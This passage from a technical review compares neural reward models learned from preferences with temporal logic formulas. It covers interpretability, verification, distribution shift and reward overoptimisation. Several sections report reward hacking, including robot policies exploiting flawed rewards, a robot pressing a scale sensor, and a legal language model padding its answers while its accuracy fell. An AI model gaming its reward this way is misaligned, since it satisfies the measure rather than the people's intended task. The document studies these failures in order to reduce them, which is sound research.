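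The symposium respondents were wrong only 8% of the time when deciding whether a particular sequence satisfied a formula. Judging one example is easier than judging everything a formula allows. This suggests having a program find the examples, since people in the capture-the-flag studies often missed the bad ones. Roy and Huang's search method does this. In their delivery example, the candidate formula "every pickup is followed by a later delivery" accepts the sequence pickup, pickup, delivery. A user who wants a delivery between any two pickups can reject that sequence without reading the formula.

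Numerical reward functions can be easy to understand too, at least when they are small. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people either a goal, given as a list of facts that must hold at the end, or a reward, given as a table of points. One entry might give a robot 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. Participants then chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right in 42 of 45 cases with goals and 41 of 45 with rewards.

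Another 15 people wrote a goal and a reward for behaviour they saw in a video. Only 18% of their goals were correct, compared with 47% of their rewards. The most common mistake with goals was to list facts that were true along the way but not at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. When the researchers repeated this with five new participants and videos that highlighted such changes, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. Temporal logic could express what many people apparently meant by their incorrect goals, since "eventually hold the suitcase" stays true after the robot puts it down.

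The high scores on these tasks show that people can predict behaviour from a few labelled numbers, which a neural reward model doesn't provide. They aren't evidence that rewards are easier to read than STL formulas, because the tasks had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and picking one of three videos is much easier than ruling out every losing plan. No participant in these experiments had to interpret learned WSTL weights, so it is unclear how well people would cope with the problems described above.

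### Looking inside a neural reward model

A single weight in a neural network usually means nothing on its own, so researchers examine how the score responds to changes in the input or what happens inside the network. Saliency maps measure how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and often show the result as a heat map over an image. A bright area around a pedestrian shows that the score is sensitive to those pixels in that frame, but not why. Kalra and Brown decided against heat maps for their Atari trees because earlier work had obtained mixed results with them.

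Some networks, such as the Preference Transformer, produce importance weights. These show which moments of a clip contributed most to its score, but not which features of those moments mattered. Because the policy trains without the weights, they explain the network's predictions of which clip a person will prefer better than they explain the behaviour the policy will learn.

A counterfactual probe changes one thing in a trajectory and computes the score again. To test whether a driving reward depends on pedestrians, one can remove the pedestrian from a simulated scene and leave the car's motion unchanged. If the score stays the same, the pedestrian does not affect the reward in that scene. Such probes work with any reward, including a formula, and need no access to its internals. But someone has to think of the right change to test, and the result applies only to the cases tested. An edited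 trajectory may also be unlike anything in the training data, which can change the score for unrelated reasons.

Recent work on language models tries to identify what a reward model responds to by using a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such an autoencoder into the reward model and trains it on ordinary comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that each score can be traced to a few features.

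*SparseRM* (2025) instead selects the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers. For a test of truthfulness, it lists the ten most prominent features in one layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-9b-it, with descriptions from a public catalogue. The descriptions include "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", and four of the ten features relate directly to judging whether a statement is correct.

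This tells a reader much more than raw network weights would. But a feature's description only summarises what tends to activate it, whereas a predicate such as "speed is below the limit" has an exact definition. A reward that penalises the "joking" feature could also penalise a correct answer with a playful tone, and one would have to test such answers to find out. Both methods were built for language models, and robot trajectories have no comparable catalogue of named features.

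### Errors that reading a tree revealed

Kalra and Brown's reward trees show most clearly that reading a reward can reveal mistakes. Their tree for balancing a pole on a cart had three questions and four leaves. They plotted how each question divided the possible pole angles and cart positions, and saw that the answers depended mostly on the angle. A small angle led to a reward of 1, but no question captured the rule that the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre. They could see this omission before training a policy, whereas they discovered the same omission in the neural reward only after training policies that started near the edge of the track and failed there.

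They call this "silent misalignment" because the policy did well under normal conditions, so its score didn't reveal the problem. For Atari, where the input is video, they sorted the frames by how strongly each question sent them left or right and looked at the frames at both extremes. In Breakout, where a player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewarded frames in which many bricks were already missing. They found no sign that it detected a ball hitting a brick. More missing bricks usually go with a higher score, so this mistake was also hard to notice from the policy's results.

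In Beam Rider, the tree gave a high reward when a shot looked likely to hit an enemy ship, but none when the ship exploded in a yellow flash. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree apparently failed to distinguish the two flashes. This error affected the policies trained on the tree, which moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Policies trained on the neural reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown had no warning of this before training them.

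This advantage is partly convenience, because a counterfactual probe could also have revealed the missing track rule in the neural reward. The probe would move the cart past the limit in a frame with the pole upright and check whether the reward falls. The tree made the omission visible to someone who had not thought to test for it. However, the readers in this study were the researchers, who knew the true objectives. People who don't know what is missing might overlook it, as many participants did in the capture-the-flag experiments. Larger trees were also harder to read. For the grid with digits from 0 to 9, the tree had 15 questions and 16 leaves, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how it sorted the digits.

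### What software can prove

Computers can often check whether a learned rule guarantees a safety property, which people in the capture-the-flag studies found hard. A program searches for a trajectory that satisfies the rule but violates the property. If it finds one, a person can look at that counterexample. If it can show that none exists, the guarantee is proved. The same kind of search can show that a rule allows much less than its author meant. Some participants in the 2022 LTL study wrote "(always red) until not red", which holds only if red is off from the start, because if red began on, it would have to stay on forever and also go off, which is impossible.

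For LTL over finite sequences, such a search always gives a definite answer. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that deciding whether any sequence satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete. A program can do it with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but the time may grow exponentially. For STL over a fixed number of time steps, a program can often translate the search into the kind of mixed-integer linear program described earlier, if the predicates and the robot's equations of motion are linear.

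The earlier proof about signs guarantees, without any search, that the weighted score ranks every satisfying trajectory above every violating one.

None of these proofs shows that the formula is the right one. A program can prove that a rule keeps the measured distance above one metre, but not that the sensor detects glass or that one metre is enough. A proof about the reward also doesn't show that a policy trained on it will satisfy the rule. Hurley and colleagues distinguish verification against a written requirement from validation against people's actual intentions, and their experiment shows how difficult people find validation.

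Small neural networks can be verified in a similar way. In a common design, each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on, so a mixed-integer program can represent it with one yes-or-no variable. The small reward network of Zhou and Biyik has 128 hidden units. If it used this design, scoring a 50-step trajectory would take 6,400 such variables, and comparing two trajectories would take 12,800. The aircraft network, with three layers of 256 units, would need 38,400 for one trajectory of that length. The formula "eventually reach the goal and always keep clear of a rectangular obstacle" needs about 250, with 50 for when the robot reaches the goal and 200 for which of the obstacle's four sides it is beyond at each step. Solvers can rule out many combinations without trying them, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Reward models built on large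 language models are far bigger, and an exhaustive proof about their scores is not practical.

The network's size is one problem. Another is that someone has to state the property in terms of the network's inputs. "The car stops while a pedestrian is on the crosswalk" is easy to write down if the input includes a signal for the pedestrian. If the input is video, nobody has an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Even when the property is clear, fitting a network to comparisons doesn't guarantee that the property will hold for every possible pair of trajectories. A solver may find a pair that the network ranks in the wrong order. People can add that pair to the training data, but the retrained network may still rank other pairs incorrectly.

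## Which reward holds up on behaviour unlike the training data?

A driving reward learned from comparisons of lawful stops may later have to score a car that runs a stop sign, a drive on an icy road, or recordings from a new camera. A temporal logic formula's main protection is that positive weights never change whether its score is positive or negative. How much this helps depends on what differs from the training data.

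| What changes | Example | What the sign guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories break the rule, and the comparisons contained no such violations | a car runs a stop sign | every violating trajectory scores below every satisfying one | the order among violating trajectories and among satisfying ones |
| The layout or the dynamics change, but the same predicates still describe them | a narrower junction, an icy road | the same, if the rule and its constants still fit | which of the satisfying trajectories people would prefer there |
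| Sensors or labels change, so the predicates give wrong values | a camera misses a pedestrian | only that the measured signals satisfy the formula | whether the trajectory really keeps to the rule |

### Violations missing from the comparisons

The protection is strongest when the predicates and the rule are right and the behaviour is new only in breaking the rule, as in the driving study's safety test. Even then, how the reward ranks violating trajectories matters when a robot can't satisfy the whole formula. With the earlier formula, "eventually reach the goal and always keep clear", and a goal weight of 1, a robot that keeps clear but stops 0.5 metres short of the goal area scores −0.5. A robot that reaches the goal but cuts 0.45 metres into the forbidden zone scores −0.45 times the clearance weight, so it ranks higher whenever that weight is below 1.11.

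Comparisons of satisfying trajectories can push this weight in the wrong direction. If a person preferred P, the earlier trajectory with more clearance, the clearance weight must be below 1.25, and most of that range favours the robot in the forbidden zone. A preference for Q, which has less clearance, implies a weight above 1.25, which favours the other robot. The more cautious person may therefore get the reward that is more lenient about violations. This happens because a larger weight makes a condition more likely to determine the score when it is violated, but less likely to when it is satisfied.

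### New layouts and new dynamics

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that a logical specification can stay the same when the environment changes, whereas numerical rewards often need new values. In their example, a program chooses between two routes to a goal. The direct route always passes through a bad state, such as a collision with a wall, for one step. On the slippery route, the program slips into a bad state with probability p and stays there forever, but otherwise avoids bad states. The aim is to reach the goal without ever entering a bad state, so the slippery route is better for every p below 1.

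Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and each step counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. The direct route then has 0.8 discounted steps in a bad state, and the slippery route has 4p on average. The slippery route gets the higher expected reward when:

r × (0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 produces the desired choice. At p = 0.3, no penalty does, because the left side is negative for every positive penalty. If the program maximises the probability of satisfying the formula "avoid bad states until the goal", it chooses the slippery route in both cases.

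The formula's advantage here comes from memory, since its value depends only on whether a bad state has ever occurred. A neural reward with memory could also apply the penalty only once. The rewards in this example were written by hand rather than learned.

Robustness can bring the problem back, because the sign property ranks single trajectories, not averages over uncertain outcomes. Suppose that success scores 1, the brief collision −1 and the permanent slip −10. If the probability of slipping is p = 0.3, the slippery route averages −2.3, so a planner that maximises average robustness would choose the certain collision.

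The constants in a rule may also be wrong for a new environment. In one experiment from *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot had to return to a blue region every 8 time units on a 5 × 5 grid and every 10 on a 7 × 7 grid. If the formula kept the 8 on the larger grid, a robot that returned every 9 time units would violate it and rank below one that returned every 8, even if people preferred the robot that returned every 9.

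### When the predicates are wrong

A single wrong reading can change the sign of a formula's score. Suppose a goal detector gives a false alarm 1% of the time, independently at each of 50 time steps. The formula "eventually reach the goal" will then appear to hold for about 39% of the trajectories that never reach it. In a sum of 50 per-step rewards, one false alarm affects only one term.

Real detector errors are often linked across time. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied this with automata that give rewards for sequences of events. In one task, a mining robot had to bring gold to a depot but couldn't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. If the robot believes a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold and treats every dig there as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 51% after two digs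 and 1 − 0.7^k after k digs. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so the probability should stay at 30%. Robots that updated their beliefs this way dug at the same cell repeatedly.

Other methods and tasks produced similar errors:

- A mining robot that treated any chance above 50% as certain often dug up pyrite from a cell it rated at 60% and went straight to the depot.
- A simulated car with only a forward-facing camera often ran a red light in reverse, because it couldn't see the light that way.
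- A cleaning robot often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the kitchen chores were done kept rising.

These programs received correct rewards during training but failed because they tracked their progress through the task incorrectly. If the same detectors supplied the predicates of a learned formula, their errors would enter the reward itself. A better method was to train a network to estimate progress from the whole history, which produced policies that did about as well as those with perfect labels. However, outside the simple mining task, this required 2,000 labelled episodes per task, and a new sensor might require new labels.

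Some tasks can't be specified from sensor readings, even perfect ones, because the sensors don't capture the distinctions those tasks depend on. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) gives conditions under which predicates tied to a robot's sensors are enough to express a task.

### Accurate neural rewards that produce bad behaviour

A neural reward model's scores for new trajectories depend on what it learned from the comparisons. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the main systematic study of how that learning goes wrong. In its three main tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

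The researchers generated trajectories with an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They used the task's true reward to decide each comparison. Pairing 324 trajectories in every possible way gave 52,326 comparisons, far more than people provided in any study described above. The reward network had two hidden layers, and the researchers tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

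They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards. In the last three columns, the first number is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the policy trained on the true one. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Score on the learned reward | Score on the true reward | Success rate |
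|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward ordered nearly all test pairs correctly, but in every task it scored the worse policy higher. The policies had reached states that the training trajectories did not cover. Poor policy training can't explain the result, because the learned reward gave a much better policy a lower score.

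In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive effect. Spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the data, so this small effect became a large reward. In the feeding task, most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the person's face and even behind the head.

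Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made the problem worse:

- **Distractor features.** These are inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as joint speeds in the reaching task. Removing them greatly improved the reaching policy, and performance fell almost steadily as the researchers left more of them in. It did not help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.
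- **Noise.** Simulated people who sometimes chose wrongly, discounted earlier moments or skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad led to much worse policies. One kind of noise made fewer than 3% of the answers wrong. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.
- **Partial observability.** In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received all the relevant inputs. When it received no information about the food, success dropped to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food itself.
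- **Model capacity.** A larger network didn't reliably help. In one comparison, it was closer to the true reward than a smaller network on the training trajectories, but further from it on the states that the policies visited.

For scratching, none of the following produced a successful policy: more data, a larger network, perfect answers or the removal of distractors. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratching motion. This input functions as a predicate, which anyone writing a template would have had to define anyway.

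Adding new comparisons during training didn't solve the problem in the one preliminary test of this approach. Over 50 rounds, the researchers added comparisons involving ten trajectories from the latest policy and continued training the reward, but the policy still did poorly. The problem was milder in a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. There, with 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward scored the better policy higher. Programs judged all the comparisons in the study, so the results show what can go wrong even with an unusually large and consistent set.

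### The same comparisons, different goals

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks in which a misleading cue accompanies the real goal. In three of them, the program must reach a goal cell while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the program moves and settles when it stops. Successful trajectories end with the program stopped at the goal, so still water predicts success, even though the water would settle wherever the program stopped. In the other three, the cue is a position or a colour. For example, the key that the program must fetch is usually yellow during training but can be any colour in the test.

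Standard reward learning found either the real goal or the cue, depending on the random seed. In one set of 25 runs, it failed in six. The researchers' own method arranges trajectories in a ranked list and chooses those whose positions would give the most information about the reward. It failed in two of 25 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard method still failed in some runs with six times as many comparisons as the researchers' method used. It needed ten times as many to produce equally consistent results.

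More comparisons could help here because the position and colour cues did not always match the goal, and obstacles sometimes stopped the program away from it. When a cue always matches the goal, comparisons cannot separate the two. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test.

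With numerical states as input, a standard reward model's accuracy on picking up the cube fell from 98% to 54%. With images, it fell from 83% to 17% on the same task and from 100% to 5% on pulling the cube. An accuracy far below 50% means the model followed colour instead of size. In a setup with two tasks and numerical states, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard methods.

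Adding a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", did help. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward network represents trajectories. Training then makes the part of the representation along that direction explain the choice, and pushes the rest to be similar for both trajectories. In the two-task setup, this raised accuracy on picking up the cube with swapped colours to 82% with 1,000 comparisons per task and 91% with 2,000. The answers and reasons were artificial, and real people may give vague or wrong ones. As with a predicate, a person names the feature that matters, but nobody has to define it exactly.

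Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training minimises the average difference between the model's predicted choice probabilities and people's actual ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the comparisons. A pair that never appears has zero weight, so two rewards that make the same predictions for all the compared pairs have the same loss, however much they disagree elsewhere. Which one training finds then depends on the network's design and its random starting point.

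Language reward models have the same problem. In a small test from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a model had to pick the odd one out among five foods. In training, four of the five always came from one category, such as fruit. The model apparently learned "not fruit" instead of "unlike the others", and on other categories it often did no better than guessing. Preferences can also vary between users. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on responses written in different styles for users with different tastes, and the best model picked the right response only 49% of the time.

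### Can a formula make the same mistake?

A formula can't depend on a cue that its template leaves out. If a template for the reaching task tests only the distance between fingertip and target, spinning the arm earns no reward. But the template's author can build in the same error that the feeding network learned. A predicate that measures how far the spoon has moved towards the face, with no upper limit, would also reward a spoon behind the head, and no choice of weights could correct that.

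Even with correct predicates, the weights can be wrong without anyone noticing. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn by imitation, shows this for linear regression. Wrong weights learned from correlated inputs still produce the right actions while the correlation lasts, but they produce wrong actions once it changes.

The same can happen with "keep clear of people and keep clear of walls". Suppose that in every training trajectory people stand against the walls, so the two margins are always equal. If both are m, the score is:

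min(w₁ × m, w₂ × m) = m × min(w₁, w₂)

Any positive weights then rank the training trajectories by m. In the table, S and T are training trajectories, while U, V and W come from a new room where people stand away from the walls.

| Trajectory | Margin to people | Margin to walls | Score, people weight 3, wall weight 1 | Score, people weight 1, wall weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
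| T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| U | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| V | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| W | −0.2 | 3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Both settings rank S above T, and both rank W last because it violates the formula. But they disagree about U and V, and no number of comparisons like S against T can show which setting is right. Fitting the scores with the Bradley-Terry model wouldn't help either, because the sizes of the scores would then provide information about the smaller weight but not about whether it belongs to people or walls.

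The margins don't have to be equal for this to happen. If one trajectory has the larger margin on both conditions, both of its weighted terms are larger, and so is their minimum, so any positive weights predict the same answer. Only a comparison where one trajectory does better on one condition and worse on the other can provide information about the weights.

This also limits how wrong a formula can be. Making every margin larger always raises the score, so the learned weights can put the wrong balance between avoiding people and avoiding walls, but they can't reward a robot for moving closer to both. The neural reward for the reaching task had no such limit, and in one direction it rewarded the arm for moving further from the target.

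Undetermined weights are also fairly easy to detect. One could keep every setting from the random search that fits the comparisons equally well, rather than only one, and check whether they agree on trajectories from a new layout. The driving and Formula 1 experiments did not include this test. Where the settings disagree, as with U and V, one reliable preference between the trajectories would show which of the two weights is larger.

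## Which reward is harder to exploit?

A reward only has to be right about most pairs of trajectories to predict people's choices. Training a policy on it is a harder test, because the optimiser searches for the highest score and may find trajectories that the reward wrongly scores highly. The robot arm that learned to spin instead of reaching its target was trained on a reward that ordered 97% of test pairs correctly. A temporal logic formula rules out some errors of this kind but not others.

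### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Suppose a robot can produce 10,000 different trajectories, with true rewards ranging from 0 to 1. A learned reward model scores every trajectory correctly except one, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 2. Only 0.02% of pairs include this trajectory, so the model orders at least 99.98% of pairs correctly. An optimiser that can reach every trajectory will still choose the bad one because it has the highest score. The regret, which is the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward of the chosen trajectory, is then 1, the largest possible value. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit Fluri and colleagues (2025) with the general point that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

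An error in the reward can do harm only if the optimiser finds it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified kind of policy that wrongly scoring a behaviour has a negligible effect if the initial policy almost never produces it. Some errors even help, because training can get stuck for a long time on a mediocre output that is much more likely than the best one, and a reward that wrongly scores the mediocre output low avoids this. Counting the pairs of outputs that a reward orders wrongly treats all these errors alike. In tests on language models, accuracy measures that accounted for the harm of each error usually predicted training results better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

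### Measurements of overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a program optimises a learned reward too far. Because human answers are expensive, they used a language reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs of responses it labelled. They then optimised the fitted rewards by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

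The true score first rose and then fell. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the new policy's distribution of responses differs from the initial one. With d as its square root, the true gain under best-of-n sampling followed this curve, where a and b depend on the reward model:

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

The gain, d(a − bd), peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(a − b log d), and the gain again rises and then falls. Training the reward models on more comparisons raised the true score and reduced the damage from over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the models were hardly better than guessing.

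Part of the loss comes from selection. If the learned score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the learned score is noise. Such noise would only slow the rise of the true score, so the fall must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or a systematic error.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, they prove for a simplified model that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

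√(the smaller of log M and K)

Optimising beyond a K of about log M therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model, the peak true scores closely followed the predicted dependence on M. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

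In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal reasoning model raised the score it was optimising, while its answers grew longer and included more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy fell: on 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a neural model built with comparisons of trajectories, which estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames. As a control, they trained other policies on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They tested the policies in simulation and on a real arm. The table gives the percentage of attempts that opened the middle drawer and the percentage that opened the upper drawer instead.

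| Policy | Simulation, success | Simulation, wrong drawer | Real arm, success | Real arm, wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Trained on Robometer with re-rendered frames | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Robometer raised both success and wrong-drawer failures, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The usual accuracy check would not have revealed it either. Given one success and one failure from the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise.

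The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each trajectory's initial probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all trajectories together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every trajectory had exactly its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. In general, a weakly optimised policy produces an outcome more often when that outcome scores above the average of the trajectories it can replace, so both outcomes can become more common even when success scores higher.

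The same rule predicted which of three object placements would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training on Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that placement and eliminated such attempts in the other two.

### What a formula removes

An agent can't exploit a formula with positive weights and true minima by making up for a violation with speed, comfort or progress elsewhere, because the weights can't change the sign of the score. For example, under the formula "eventually, the middle drawer is open by at least 54 millimetres", a robot that leaves the middle drawer shut scores −54, however far it pulls out the upper one.

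The simulator's record in the drawer experiment works much like such a predicate, and training on it left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. Because that record was the true reward by definition, the experiment shows the value of a correct predicate, but not how easily someone could write one for a robot that has only a camera.

Rewards that add separate terms are easier to exploit because a model can earn one term without the others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that earns points for a correct answer and for putting the answer in the required format. If the problems are still too hard, the model learns the format but its answers stay wrong. If the reward were the smaller of the two terms, good formatting would earn nothing without a correct answer. But the model would then get no reward until it solved a problem, which makes learning harder.

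The example of the slippery route showed that this guarantee doesn't extend to averages, which reinforcement learning maximises. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) warn that a policy with high average robustness may still violate the formula often, so they maximise the probability of satisfying it instead.

### Loopholes that remain

A trajectory can satisfy a formula and still be useless or harmful. In the following hypothetical examples, a hospital robot has to bring medicine to a ward. All weights are 1, and the number after each trajectory is its robustness.

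| What the robot exploits | Formula | Useful trajectory | Exploiting trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition of a rule | always: if a person is within 5 m, speed is below 0.5 m/s | drives at 0.2 m/s and passes a person at 2 m: 0.3 | stands in a basement, 30 m from anyone: 25 |
| Unneeded margin | always keep 0.5 m from obstacles | drives down a corridor with 0.8 m of clearance: 0.3 | parks in an empty hall, 6 m from the nearest wall: 5.5 |
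| Terms that don't decide the minimum | always keep 0.5 m from obstacles, and always keep the tray's tilt below 10° | passes a door with 0.6 m of clearance, tilting the tray by at most 2°: 0.1 | passes the same door, tilting the tray by 9.8°: 0.1 |
| A sensor | eventually, the scale on the ward's shelf shows more than 0.2 kg | puts down 0.25 kg of medicine: 0.05 | presses on the empty shelf until the scale shows 2 kg: 1.8 |
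| Something the formula leaves out | eventually come within 1 m of the ward's desk, and always keep 0.5 m from people | drives round a drip stand, passing a person at 0.9 m: 0.4 | knocks the drip stand over, staying 1.2 m from people: 0.7 |

A robot can score well on a conditional rule by avoiding the condition. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of two numbers, the negative of A's margin and B's margin. For the robot that passes a person at 2 metres, these are −3 and 0.3, so the robustness is 0.3. For the robot in the basement, they are 25 and 0.5, so the robustness is 25. The robot in the basement scores higher without having to show that it can drive carefully near people.

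**Collecting margin.** The parked robot keeps earning a higher score for unnecessary clearance. If it has the larger margin at every moment, it cannot rank lower under any positive weights, however people answer the preference questions. Adding "eventually reach the ward" to the formula makes both idle robots violate it. The robot could still gain clearance by waiting until the corridors are empty or taking a long detour, within its deadline. Its designer could also cap the clearance margin at, say, half a metre, but all trajectories with more clearance would then tie on this term.

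If every route to the ward goes through the narrow door, no trajectory can score above 0.1, however well it does on the other terms. Holding the tray steadier than the 10-degree limit requires then earns no extra reward, even if it would prevent spills. A reward that adds up its terms would still increase as the tray got steadier.

The scale readings from both trajectories satisfy the formula, so the formula can't distinguish manipulating the sensor from doing the task. A network that received only the scale readings would have the same problem. A network that also received video might learn the difference if the human comparisons included such cases.

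**Causing unmentioned harm.** The formula has no term for the drip stand, so it doesn't penalise the collision, which here even lets the robot stay further from people. A neural reward has an advantage here. If people reject clips in which a robot knocks things over, the network may learn to penalise that behaviour, even though nobody thought of drip stands beforehand.

### Training policies on STL rewards

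In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) explain that for tasks of fixed length, a formula can be turned into a reward without changing which policy is best, by giving 1 at the end if the trajectory satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Without a time limit, an equivalent reward may not exist. Their proof uses a choice between two actions for the task "eventually reach the goal". The first reaches the goal at once half the time and otherwise never does. The second always gets there but may take many steps. Standard reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and the second action has a 5% chance per step of reaching the goal, their formulas give the first action an expected reward of 4.5 and the second 2.8. The program then chooses the action that fails half the time. The specification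 is correct, but translating it into a discounted reward changes which action is best.

Even a correct translation can be hard to learn from. The program may try many trajectories before one earns a reward, and the reward depends on past events that the current state doesn't record. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, tested how much extra guidance a policy needs. Their program splits a formula into subgoals, chooses a time for each and gives the policy a memory of its progress. On ten formulas for a simple moving point, these rewards led to the following success rates:

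| Reward | Trajectories satisfying the formula |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 12% |
| Robustness and a penalty for broken constraints | 47% |
| The same, plus a reward for approaching the next subgoal | 85% |
| All terms, including bonuses for completed subgoals | 89% |

The extra terms solve most of the learning problem, but they make the reward a sum again, so one term can outweigh another. In three of the five environments, the full reward adds 20 for each subgoal and subtracts 3 at every step after a constraint has been broken. Suppose a robot can reach its last subgoal in time only by cutting through a forbidden area six steps before the end. Ignoring discounting and the other terms, it gains 20 and loses 18. Missing the subgoal would also violate the formula, but the robot earns more reward by entering the forbidden area. This is an inference from the published weights, and Meng and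 colleagues don't report such behaviour.

A reward machine is an automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives a reward at each step. Bozkurt and colleagues build one directly from an STL formula and prove that a policy earning the maximum total reward satisfies the formula with probability 1. In one experiment, the formula required a signal to rise above 3, later fall below −3 and always stay between −6 and 6. The signal also had to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to either target region. Policies trained with the reward machine always or nearly always satisfied this formula in five simulated environments. Policies trained on robustness, with past observations as memory, did much worse on this formula than on a simpler version without the 30-step limit.

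In one environment, a cart with a pole balanced on it, the formula depended only on the cart's position. The researchers had also removed the usual reward and the rule that ends an attempt when the pole falls. A policy could therefore drop the pole and still satisfy the formula perfectly. It is unknown whether any policy did this, because neither satisfaction nor robustness depends on the pole.

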